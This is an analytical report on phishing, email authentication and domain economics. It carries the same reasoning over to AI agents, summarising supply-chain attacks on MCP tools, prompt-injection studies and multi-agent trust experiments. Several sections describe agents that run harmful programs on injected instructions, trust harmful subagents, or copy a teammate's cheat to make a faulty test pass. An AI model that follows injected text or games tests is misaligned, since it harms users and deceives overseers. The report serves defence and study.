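The reported share of phishing that passes DMARC also depends on where the filter sits. Suppose 1,000 phishing emails arrive and half pass DMARC. The mail provider blocks 400 of those that fail and 100 of those that pass. A security product behind that provider receives the remaining 500, of which 400, or 80%, have passed. Its vendor can accurately report 80% even though the share among all 1,000 was 50%.

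These companies sell products that inspect mail after authentication, so a high figure is good advertising. They all report that a lot of phishing passes authentication, which is all the worked example above requires. But their figures can't establish how much passes or how fast the share has grown.

### Attackers who buy their own domains

Phishers also need somewhere to send their victims, usually a website with a fake login or payment page. They can break into somebody else's site or register their own domain. Several groups have estimated how often they register one.

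The consulting firm Interisle studied almost two million phishing attacks between May 2024 and April 2025 for *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025). It found that attackers had registered 77% of the 1.5 million domains involved, and had bought 37% of all the domains through bulk registration services. In an update, *Phishing Landscape 2026*, Strutt and Piscitello (2026) put the share registered by attackers at about three quarters in recent years. The share varies more by quarter. The Cybercrime Information Center, a related project, reports in *Phishing Activity* (2026) that it was about 64% from November 2025 to January 2026, 80% in the next quarter, and 81% (914,576 domains) from May to July.

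Academic estimates are lower. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024 and judged that attackers had registered 66.1% of them. In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) started with 108,000 phishing domains and kept only 28,000, about 26%, as certain enough to study.

| Source | Share registered by attackers | What counts |
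|---|---|---|
| Nosyk and colleagues | About 26% | Domains registered in the 90 days before a blocklist named them, and then shut down within a month |
| Lim and colleagues | 66.1% | Domains with a brand name, an imitation of one, a random-looking name, or signs of bulk purchase |
| Interisle | 77% | Domains that its tests identify as malicious; it treats all others as hacked |

The disagreement comes mostly from these definitions. Nosyk and colleagues wanted a sample free of hacked sites and accepted that they would miss many malicious ones, so their 26% is a lower bound. Lim and colleagues' rules may count some legitimate domains as malicious, such as that of a hacked shop with a brand in its name. The true share is probably well above half, which is enough to show that attackers can easily get new names.

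Of the domains Lim and colleagues attributed to attackers, 194,099 (43%) contained no English word and neither used nor imitated a brand they had searched for. A phisher can hide such a name behind a button in an email, or rely on a phone that barely shows it, so attacker-owned domains are a much wider category than lookalike domains.

### Did authentication cause the move?

Interisle and the academic teams counted mostly the addresses of phishing websites, while DMARC checks the sender's domain in an email. Phishers would have needed websites even without DMARC, because forging acme.example in a From line never gave them a place to host a fake Acme login page. The domain figures therefore can't support the claim that phishers turned to buying domains because DMARC blocked forgery.

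Some of the websites have no connection with email. Interisle examined 37,000 domains behind a scam that sends American drivers false bills for unpaid road tolls, mostly by text message.

Lookalike names are also older than DMARC. Researchers were already studying misspelled domains in 2006, six years before DMARC became public. In *Identifying Subdomain Doppelgänger Attacks against Companies*, Simpson and Moore searched .com registration records from 2009 to 2022 for one kind of lookalike, which joins a company's real subdomain to its domain, such as mail-acme.com in place of mail.acme.com. They found 84,952 of these names, aimed at 24,343 companies. Registrations stayed roughly level or fell slightly as DMARC adoption grew after 2018, when they should have climbed if DMARC had pushed attackers towards lookalikes. They peaked in 2015, largely because of names that imitated four companies.

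This is decent evidence against a large shift, but it covers only one pattern under one domain ending. Attackers might have moved to other patterns or cheaper endings. The companies themselves made some of the registrations defensively.

Total phishing doesn't track DMARC adoption either. APWG (2026), an industry association that collects phishing reports, counted 425,808 attacks in June 2026, the most in any month since April 2023. Phishing fell and then rose again while DMARC adoption kept growing. Interisle's October 2026 study, summarised in the Cybercrime Information Center's *Cybercrime Supply Chain Studies* (2026), found a 56% rise in phishing attacks over a year and attributed it to easy access to cheap domains and hosting.

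PhishPot's 10% is more relevant because it concerns senders, but even that figure could arise without any attacker changing their behaviour. If phishers send 500 forged emails and 450 of other kinds, and mail servers use authentication to refuse 450 of the forgeries, only 10% of the phishing that people receive is forged.

To settle the matter, researchers would need a large mail provider's records of every message offered to it, including those it refused, for several years. They could then follow companies that adopted a "reject" policy at different times and compare each with similar companies that had not yet done so. For each company they would count exact-domain forgeries, lookalike senders, false display names and hijacked accounts, and calculate:

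```
share displaced = rise in other attacks imitating the company
                  / fall in forgeries of its domain
```

If forgeries of Acme fell by 900 a month, from 1,000 to 100, while other imitations of Acme rose by 450, from 200 to 650, and neither number changed for similar companies, then half of the drop in forgeries would have been displaced into other imitations. The researchers would also have to check whether the attackers had started forging another company instead. Google or Microsoft could run this study with data they already have.

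For now, the safest reading is that authentication removed much of the forged mail from inboxes, and that attackers could use lookalike domains and domains they owned before, during and after its adoption. How many forgers switched to these domains is unknown.

### Why cheap names defeat identity checks

An identity check is useful against someone who wants to keep using the same identity. If a phisher can drop acme-billing.example after one day and buy acme-accounts.example, a perfect record of the first domain's behaviour does nothing to protect the next victim. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick argued that when names cost almost nothing, a community has to distrust newcomers in general, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

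*Submission of Interisle research report* (Rose and Aaron, 2026) counts about 85 million domains created in 2025 under generic endings such as .com and .top. By May 2026, security companies had put 8.5 million of them, or 10%, on blocklists for spam, phishing or malware. The report projects that bad actors may have bought 16.8 million, or 20%, but this depends on an estimate that for every three blocklisted domains, the same buyers hold two more that nobody has noticed.

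Phishers tend to register domains where prices are low. In Nosyk and colleagues' statistical model, each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more malicious registrations. Registrars that let customers' software buy names or open accounts automatically had 401% more, while strict rules on who may register were associated with 63% fewer. According to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025), phishing domains cost $4.71 on average and harmless ones $8.62. ICANN, which oversees the domain name system and funded the study, stresses that these are correlations.

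A small calculation shows how far price can deter attackers. Suppose one recipient in 10,000 pays a false invoice for $400, so each delivered message earns an attacker four cents on average. If a new domain can deliver 5,000 messages before filters block it, the attacker earns an average of $200 per domain.

| Situation | Messages delivered | Income | Cost | Profit per name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
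| Name costs $4.71 | 5,000 | $200 | $4.71 | $195.29 |
| Name costs $8.62 | 5,000 | $200 | $8.62 | $191.38 |
| Filters let a new name deliver only 100 messages | 100 | $4 | $4.71 | −$0.71 |
| Attacker first spends $60 giving the name a good record | 5,000 | $200 | $64.71 | $135.29 |
| Attacker also needs a stolen identity for each name, at $100 | 5,000 | $200 | $164.71 | $35.29 |

Apart from the two prices, the numbers in this example are invented. Nearly doubling the price hardly changes the attacker's profit. This is compatible with the 49% result, which comes from comparing registrars and domain endings. An attacker will switch to a cheaper registrar or domain ending even if the saving is tiny compared with the expected income. The result doesn't imply that raising every price by a dollar would reduce phishing by anything close to a third.

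The history of individual domain endings supports this caution. Freenom, which gave away names under .tk and several other endings, stopped doing so in 2023. Lim and colleagues attributed 10,931 .tk phishing domains to attackers in 2022 and 52 in the first ten months of 2024. Over the same period, the count for .shop rose from 2,790 to 11,081. They also point to growth in .cn, but that is less convincing because the .cn count fell from 9,234 in 2022 to 2,045 in 2023 and only partly recovered. Nosyk and colleagues cite earlier research which found that spammers had left .cn after its operator raised the minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and tightened its rules.

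Reputation works better because it limits what a phisher can earn from a new name. A mail provider that has never seen a domain can slow its messages down or send them to the spam folder until the domain has built up a record. The phisher can't avoid this by finding a cheaper seller, but they can wait. Rose and Aaron report that some criminals leave names unused for months so that filters will no longer treat them as new, and that in the second half of 2025 blocklists added 2.32 million names from 2024. A waiting period therefore works best when filters also require a history of wanted mail, because an attacker with hundreds of names loses little by waiting.

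Registration controls also hinder attackers, but how much depends on how well the registry enforces them. ICANN notes that Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both verify identities, yet .dk has little abuse and .cn is among the most abused. Faster removal seems to matter less. Lim and colleagues found that phishing domains stayed reachable for an average of 11.5 days after detection, but Nosyk and colleagues saw little connection between the speed of removal and the amount of abuse. Phishers can collect passwords within hours, so removing a domain on the second day is usually too late to stop the attack.

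Honest newcomers also suffer. Of the .top domains created in 2025, 34.6% appeared on blocklists, compared with 4.9% of new .com domains. A filter that penalised every new .top domain would catch many criminals, but it would also penalise a larger number of owners against whom nobody had any evidence.

These measures do little against targeted fraud. If an attacker sends one message from acme-billing.example to a customer who owes Acme $50,000, even a 1% chance of payment is worth $500. Neither a daily limit of 100 messages nor the price of the domain name would stop this attack. The customer needs a way to notice that the domain is wrong, or a rule that staff confirm new bank details by telephone.

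### Reputation needs an identity that others can't borrow

Authentication was still useful, because every defence just described has to attach a record to an identity, and authentication keeps forgers from adding to Acme's record.

Network addresses are a poor substitute for authenticated domains, because many unrelated customers may share one of Amazon's addresses while Acme alone controls acme.example. Luo and colleagues found that three networks belonging to Amazon and Microsoft sent 31% of the phishing in their data and about 60% of the clean mail, so a filter couldn't block them without also blocking clean mail. Other networks sent mostly phishing, but few did so for long. Of the 132 that met the researchers' test for a high concentration of phishing in at least one of three months, only nine met it in all three. Network reputation still has some value when a filter updates it constantly,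 and in live use it helped Barracuda catch 3 to 5% more attacks.

PiMRef detects phishing by comparing the organisation named in a message with the sender's domain. This links the domain to the organisation a reader has in mind, which DMARC doesn't do. The comparison makes sense only if the domain is genuine, so Liu and colleagues rely on SPF, DKIM and DMARC to remove exact forgeries first.

The tool also needs a good list of organisations and their domains. The researchers built one with 3,650 organisations and 4,536 domains, using an AI agent that took about seven minutes per organisation. Legitimate organisations make this difficult by sending mail from unexpected domains. On about 90,000 legitimate emails, the tool raised 250 false alarms, including a *Wall Street Journal* newsletter from dowjones.com and a US tax service newsletter from govdelivery.com. Readers of such newsletters also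 learn not to worry about unfamiliar domains.

Attackers can exploit other people's reputations as well as build their own. A phishing page on a free web-hosting service uses the host's reputable domain, and the Cybercrime Information Center counted 102,947 such attacks from May to July 2026, about 7% of the total. A hijacked mailbox gives an attacker the same advantage in email, so the accounts with the best reputations are the most valuable to steal.

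### The counterfeit Postmark server

Attacks on agents' tools began within a year of MCP's launch. Companies use Postmark to send automatic emails such as receipts and password resets. Postmark had published the code for an MCP server that let an AI assistant send mail through a customer's Postmark account. Someone with no connection to the company then published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public catalogue from which developers install software.

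The first 15 versions of the package worked as advertised. In September 2025, version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put an outside address in the blind-copy field of every email the assistant sent. Koi Security, the company that reported the attack, estimated that developers were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package.

A login would not have helped, because the server ran on the customer's own machine and used the customer's real Postmark credentials. Postmark therefore received properly authorised requests to send email with one extra recipient. npm had also authenticated the publisher, in the sense that the same account released every version, but nobody had checked whether that account had any right to use Postmark's name.

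A check of that kind, which closely resembles DMARC alignment, would have helped. The official MCP registry does something similar by requiring the first part of an entry's name to match a domain or GitHub account that the publisher has proved they control. An impostor could not publish there under Postmark's domain but could still publish "postmark-mcp" under their own account. A developer who looks only at the second half of the name would be no safer than an email reader whose phone shows only "Acme Billing".

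The clean versions served the same purpose as an aged domain. Developers who tested the package when they installed it found nothing wrong because the attacker had not yet added the malicious code.

### Lookalike entries and stolen tokens

Cheap names cause the same trouble in agent catalogues as in the domain market. In February 2026 Koi Security examined ClawHub, a catalogue of add-on "skills" for the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, and judged 341 of 2,857 skills to be malicious. Nearly all of these belonged to a single campaign, in which attackers wrote instructions telling users to install password-stealing software disguised as a prerequisite. Some of the malicious skills had misspellings of "ClawHub" as their names.

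ClawHub required publishers to have a GitHub account at least one week old, which combined authentication with a waiting period. The attackers met both conditions. Stronger authentication would have made it more effective to ban a publisher after discovering an attack, provided that new accounts were hard to get, but someone would still have had to read a skill or run it somewhere safe to learn what it did.

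The other half of the prediction was that attackers would use real accounts. In August 2025 thieves stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift's customers had connected it to their records at Salesforce, a business database service. The thieves used the tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. Their requests to Salesforce carried a known application's valid tokens, much as mail from a hijacked account carries valid DKIM signatures.

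Drift was not using MCP, but MCP relies on the same kind of token. Better authentication could have helped. A service can tie a token to a secret key that stays on the rightful holder's machine, which makes a copied token useless by itself. Narrower permissions and shorter lifetimes would have limited the damage further. None of these measures would have stopped a thief who controlled Drift's own servers and could use its keys from there.

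### Tools that change after approval

Postmark's impostor waited for a new version before attacking, but researchers have found that a tool can sometimes change with even less notice. Cursor, an AI code editor, used to ask users to approve each MCP server in a project once. In August 2025 the security company Check Point disclosed that Cursor kept trusting a server after approval even if somebody replaced its command. Anyone who could edit a shared project could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and substitute a malicious one that would run whenever the colleague opened the project. Cursor fixed this by asking for approval again after any change. Check Point demonstrated the attack on its own systems and did not report any victims.

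Authentication would have made little difference, since the attacker in this case has legitimate access to the project or is using the account of someone who does. A signature wouldn't help much either, because a tool's publisher can sign the harmful version with the same key as the harmless one, and both signatures will be valid.

The better protection is to tie the user's approval to specific contents. When the user approves a command, a package and a tool's description, the application can store a hash of them and stop if any of them changes. DKIM also uses a hash to detect altered text, but with DKIM the sender vouches for the text instead of the user. However, every legitimate update also triggers a warning, and users who see many harmless warnings will start to click through them.

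For a remote server, the method covers only part of the problem, because the application can compare today's tool descriptions with last month's but can't see the program behind them. An operator could leave every description unchanged and start copying customers' emails to somebody else, as the false Postmark package did. The user would have to rely on the operator's record, outside audits, or limits that stop the tool from sending data anywhere it doesn't need to.

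All these cases come from security companies that look for such attacks and benefit from publicity, and nobody has published a count of attacks on agents comparable to Interisle's count of phishing. The cases therefore can't show how common each method is. They are still relevant to the argument about cause, because the impostors on npm and ClawHub chose familiar or similar names from the start, when no authentication rule there had driven them away from another method.

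## Experiments on how people and AI agents treat authenticated senders

Authentication gives a recipient accurate information about a sender, but the recipient still has to use it. Researchers have tested how people respond to simulated phishing emails, with and without warnings, and how AI agents respond to harmful instructions from users, documents and other agents. People often overlook information about the sender, and agents often act on harmful instructions even when the source is genuine.

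### Forged mail at 35 providers in 2018

Hu and Wang (2018), in *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks*, opened accounts at 35 popular mail services and sent each one 1,500 forged emails, 52,500 in total. The forged sender addresses used 30 real domains. Ten had no authentication records, ten had records with a lenient policy, and ten had records with a policy of rejecting emails that fail authentication.

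| Condition | Forgeries that reached the inbox |
|---|---|
| Forged domain had no authentication records | 60.5% |
| Forged domain had a lenient policy | 47.3% |
| Forged domain had a "reject" policy | 28.4% |
| Mail service made no checks | 94.2% |
| Mail service checked SPF or DKIM, but not DMARC | 39.3% |
| Mail service checked all three | 39.0% |

At least one forgery reached the inbox at 34 of the 35 services. Hotmail, the exception, also delivered one when the researchers imitated somebody in the recipient's contacts. Checking DMARC made almost no difference overall, partly because two-thirds of the forged domains had no strict policy. Gmail delivered 93% of the forgeries when the forged domain had no records and none when it had a "reject" policy. Other services checked DMARC but didn't always follow the policy. Fastmail, for example, delivered 64% of the forgeries of "reject" domains.

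Only nine of the services ever displayed a warning, and only four did so in their mobile apps. When a forgery imitated a known contact, 25 services made it look convincing by displaying that person's photo, contact card or past emails beside it. The Czech service Seznam put a green tick and the words "trusted address" on a forgery.

These delivery rates are out of date. In January 2018, only 5.1% of the million most popular domains had a valid DMARC record, and Gmail has since made authentication a condition of delivery.

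### Whether a warning stops people clicking

Hu and Wang also tested readers. They recruited 488 Yahoo Mail users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, for what looked like a survey about email habits. Ten days later they sent participants a fake message made to look like it came from Mechanical Turk's support address. One group's copy included a text warning about the sender.

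Of the 94 people who opened the email without a warning, 46 (48.9%) clicked its link, compared with 32 of the 86 (37.2%) who opened it with a warning. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 3 percentage points more clicks with the warning to 26 points fewer, so the experiment was too small to show whether the warning worked.

*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (Hu and Wang, 2018), a preprint from the same project, also reports a role-playing test with 425 people. Participants looked at screenshots and chose how an imaginary employee would respond. Here warnings cut clicks by 12.3% to 37.9%, depending on the email, and every reduction was statistically significant. People probably notice a warning more easily when judging emails is their task than when a message interrupts their work.

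*Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) reports a later, much larger field test in which a German university hospital worked with the researchers to send fake phishing emails to 7,044 staff accounts. In the second round, in May 2024, every email offered a cafeteria voucher and led to a copy of the hospital's login page. The researchers randomly divided the accounts into 12 sets of nearly 600. One set received the plain email, and each of the others received it with a different protection.

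| Protection | Effect on use of the fake login form |
|---|---|
| Sender's display name removed, leaving only the address | Negligible |
| [EXTERNAL] tag in the subject or From line alone | Weak, not significant |
| [EXTERNAL] banner in the message | 53% lower |
| Several [EXTERNAL] tags combined | 58% lower |
| Warning page after the click | 44% lower |
| Links disabled | 61% lower |
| Explicit phishing warning, or delivery to the spam folder | 81–94% lower |

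An [EXTERNAL] tag accurately identifies the sender as external, but it appears on honest mail from outside as well as on phishing, so readers must still judge whether a message is suspicious. With an explicit warning, they don't have to make that judgment themselves, which may explain why the warning had a much larger effect.

The researchers set up the hospital's system to warn about every fake email. A real filter misses some phishing and flags some legitimate mail, and Tolsdorf and colleagues expect their results to be an upper bound. A warning triggered only by failed authentication would never appear on mail from a lookalike domain. Neither experiment tested lookalike addresses or verified logos, so the results don't show whether a customer would notice if Acme's usual BIMI logo were missing.

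### Harmful instructions from a user, a document and another agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models available by July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model ran an agent that could execute commands on a test computer. The researchers tried to make the agent install a harmful program, with the instruction coming from three different sources.

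| Source of the instruction | Models that ran the program |
|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Hidden text in a document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent that had read such a document | 18 of 18 (100%) |

These percentages count models, not attacks. The researchers tried six versions of the instruction up to three times each, and classed a model as vulnerable if any of those 18 tries succeeded. Even a model that ran the program in only 10% of independent tries would probably have failed this test:

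```
chance of at least one success in 18 tries
   = 1 - (1 - 0.10)^18
   = 0.85
```

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat fellow agents as inherently trustworthy. That conclusion rests on only three models, because the other 15 ran the program in every setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 did not run it when prompted by the document, and Llama 4 did not run it when prompted by either the document or the user, but all three ran it when another agent passed it on.

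Those three models may simply have been performing their assigned role. The second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's requests, and it received the command without the persuasive text around it. The models also had only a brief general instruction to work securely. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may behave differently.

Authentication would not have prevented the attack through the other agent, because the first agent was what it appeared to be. The second agent could have verified the first's certificate, card and token and still have run the same program.

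### Hostile text in web pages and A2A messages

Prompt injection through web pages has also succeeded at high rates. In *Silent Egress* (2026), an agent using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, read pages containing an attacker's instructions and contacted the attacker's server in about 88% of 480 runs. It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. In the simplest version of the test, the attack succeeded at least 96.7% of the time whether the instructions were in the page's main text, title, links or metadata. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) cites another study in which injections succeeded more than 80% of the time against five web agents.

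Some A2A tests are much smaller. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) started from Google's sample code for the protocol and built a group of agents, one of which held a secret and was told not to reveal it. The test of that group used one 8-billion-parameter model and five trials, too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

The hostile web pages would have been just as dangerous with valid TLS certificates. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) treats all outside providers, including MCP servers, as untrusted because the user doesn't control them. It describes the agent as "honest but vulnerable", meaning that the agent doesn't set out to break the user's rules but may mistake a provider's text for instructions.

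### Proving that an agent's identity is genuine

An agent that delegates work must also decide which other agents to rely on. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice in 27,826 runs with eight models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3. A lead agent could consult four subagents, one of which had a harmful aim. The researchers varied the labels that described each subagent, such as its model name or whether it was from the lead agent's model family.

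The lead agent obtained the harmful subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The labels may not explain the whole increase, because the models behind them also changed in the paper's worked examples. When another subagent contradicted the harmful answer, the lead agent still acted on the harmful one in 72% of cases on average.

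Mao and colleagues then tried several defences with one model, MiniMax-M3, in three kinds of agent software. One defence proved that the displayed identities were genuine, and another hid them. In the table, a higher score means more harm remained at the end.

| Agent software | No defence | Identities proved genuine | Identities hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 |
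| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 |

Harm rose in all three when the researchers proved the identities genuine. Mao and colleagues suggest that the proof made the labels more credible, even though the subagent behind one of them was still harmful. Similarly, the hijacked Acme mailbox's valid signature could make a false invoice more convincing.

The evidence is thin, however. The increase in OpenClaw was only 0.2 points. Hiding the identities also raised harm slightly in the other two programs, although it improved most of the study's other measures. The labels described AI models, so a lead agent might respond differently to proof that a subagent belongs to a particular company.

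### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

A genuine teammate can also spread bad behaviour without any outside attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one wrong test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and report any task they couldn't complete. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

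When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of earlier submissions, where software marked a program as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record gave the cheat no label, compared with 82% if it marked the cheat as accepted.

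Verifying a teammate's identity would not prevent the cheating here, because nobody was impersonating a teammate. A signature would correctly confirm that a real teammate had written the cheat, and another could confirm that the real testing software had accepted it, but the next agent would still see a method that worked and a sign that the system allowed it. In one of Vaid's tests, showing lone agents a working cheat raised the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the cheat to an accepted teammate made no further difference.

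Signatures could help with the clean-up, because they would show which agent introduced the cheat and which later work might depend on it. They might also prevent an outsider from adding cheats to the record. But both uses require another way to recognise cheating.

The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. They show that a bad example can spread quickly, but not how often it does in companies' own systems.

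### Where agents differ from people

Software can check a sender far more reliably than hospital staff, who can get tired or learn to ignore warnings. If Birch stores Acme's public key in its purchasing agent, a practice called pinning, ordinary code can reject the lookalike at acme-billing.example every time, however convincing its description is.

Pinning doesn't help when Birch's language model picks an unfamiliar tool from a public catalogue, because an attacker can write a tool description that makes the model more likely to pick that tool. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work in which forged Agent Cards changed which agent a client selected.

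Agents also share weaknesses in a way that people don't. Text that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead many others with the same tools and instructions. An update can improve all the copies at once, but it may also introduce new weaknesses.

Results go out of date quickly and vary between models. In Vaid's study, seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A company therefore can't assume that a model is safe because of who made it, and needs to repeat its tests whenever the model changes.

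### Keeping data apart from instructions

The defences that don't depend on a sender's identity either control how hostile content can influence an agent or limit what a misled agent can do. One way to control its influence is to prevent the model that plans the work from reading outside text. If Dana asks her assistant to pay Acme's latest invoice, the system could work like this:

1. A planning model reads only Dana's request. It writes a plan to find the invoice, extract the amount and pay the account that Birch already holds for Acme.
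2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns an invoice number and an amount.
3. Ordinary code checks that both have the right form and passes them to the payment tool.

An instruction in the invoice to forward Dana's email would have no effect, because the second model can't send email and the code accepts only those two values. The attacker might still make the second model return the wrong amount, but couldn't change the bank account, which comes from Birch's own records.

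The method suits tasks whose steps are clear in advance. It works less well when Dana asks her assistant to deal with her inbox, because other people's requests should then affect what it does. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives the example of an email that led an assistant to confirm that its user would moderate a conference panel. The email made the request sound urgent and routine and supplied the wording of the reply, but didn't claim that the user had approved. A scheduling assistant should answer some messages like this, so a rule against following any outside request would make it useless.

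An easier alternative is to mark outside text as data and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. This protection is weaker because the model may follow them anyway.

### Narrow permissions and human approval

Narrow permissions limit the damage when a model follows hostile text. The agent in *Silent Egress* could contact the attacker's server. If its software had allowed connections only to approved addresses, the same instructions would have failed unless the attacker controlled one of those addresses. An agent that only reads invoices doesn't need the ability to run commands, which every model in Lupinacci and colleagues' main tests had. For an agent that makes payments, a daily limit of $500 would cap each day's loss at that amount.

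Some useful tasks need more authority than this, and for those the system can pause and ask a person before a large payment, a deletion or a message to a new recipient. The check has to come before the action. In Mao and colleagues' runs, harm spread in 13.4% of tasks when the lead agent corrected its decision before the first action, and in 56.5% when it corrected it afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the damage remained in 96.1% of cases.

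The hospital experiment suggests how to ask for approval. A request to approve every file would resemble an [EXTERNAL] tag. A request that appears only when a supplier's bank account changes, and shows the old and new account numbers, gives Dana something specific to check. Ordinary software should fill in the account numbers, because a misled model could describe the payment incorrectly.

Automatic checks can reduce the number of questions, but their results are mixed. When Mao and colleagues required a check before each change, six of eight measures of vulnerability improved in OpenCode, but the time per task rose from 153 to 341 seconds. In OpenClaw, six of the eight got worse. OpenClaw often failed to return the safer subagents' answers to the lead agent, so little good evidence reached the check.

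### Attackers who adapt

According to *The Long Con on the Web*, standard prompt injection tests plant instructions once and record whether the agent follows them. A defence may do well on such a test because it recognises those particular texts. A real attacker can rewrite a text after each failure, and the successful email about the conference panel was the seventh version.

An attacker can also gain from repetition alone. If a defence stops 98% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

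```
1 - 0.98^100 = 0.87
```

Email authentication is less vulnerable to repeated attempts. A forger without Acme's private key can't produce a valid DKIM signature by sending the message 100 times, whereas a defence that relies on a language model to recognise hostile text has no comparable guarantee.

*The Long Con on the Web* describes attacks that earn an agent's trust with genuine help and exploit it later, as the counterfeit Postmark package did with developers. Relying on a sender's good record protects an agent from careless or short-lived attackers, but it can make a patient attacker more dangerous.

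Defences that depend on the model's reactions, such as warnings, hidden labels and instructions to be careful, are the most vulnerable to new wording. Mao and colleagues tested their defences on fixed scenarios, so their results may overstate how well the defences work against an attacker who knows which one is in use. A payment limit or a missing tool doesn't depend on wording, so the attacker has to find a fault in the surrounding software, stay within the limit or deceive the person who approves exceptions.

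### What a protocol could carry

MCP and A2A can't determine whether a text is hostile, but they could carry information that helps other software limit its effects. The most useful addition might be a record that separates who delivered a text from who wrote it. If Acme's support desk passes a customer's complaint to Birch's assistant, the record could be:

```
delivered by:  support.acme.example   (verified)
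written by:    a customer             (not verified)
permitted use: information only
```

Birch's software could then block any payment based on the complaint unless Dana approved it. The record would have to stay with the text as agents summarised it and passed it on. Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that summaries and stored notes often lost the fact that a claimed permission was unverified, and recommended attaching that status to the claim as structured data.

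The same structure could carry the signed limits on Dana's payment, instead of a sentence such as "Dana has approved this". The bank's software could then check the payment without using a language model to interpret anything.

Strict rules based on such records would make agents less convenient. Once a model has read an unverified text, anything it writes might reflect that text, so software enforcing these rules would have to treat all the model's later output as unverified too. An assistant that had read one stranger's email could do very little without asking Dana. Developers could reduce the problem by starting a fresh session for each task or by using the two-model arrangement, but either would take more work and slow down answers.

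The receiver must also trust whoever fills in the record, just as receivers using ARC must trust forwarders. Acme's support desk could wrongly list a customer's message as its own. If Acme had signed the record, Birch could at least prove that Acme supplied the false information and stop trusting Acme's claims about who wrote a text.
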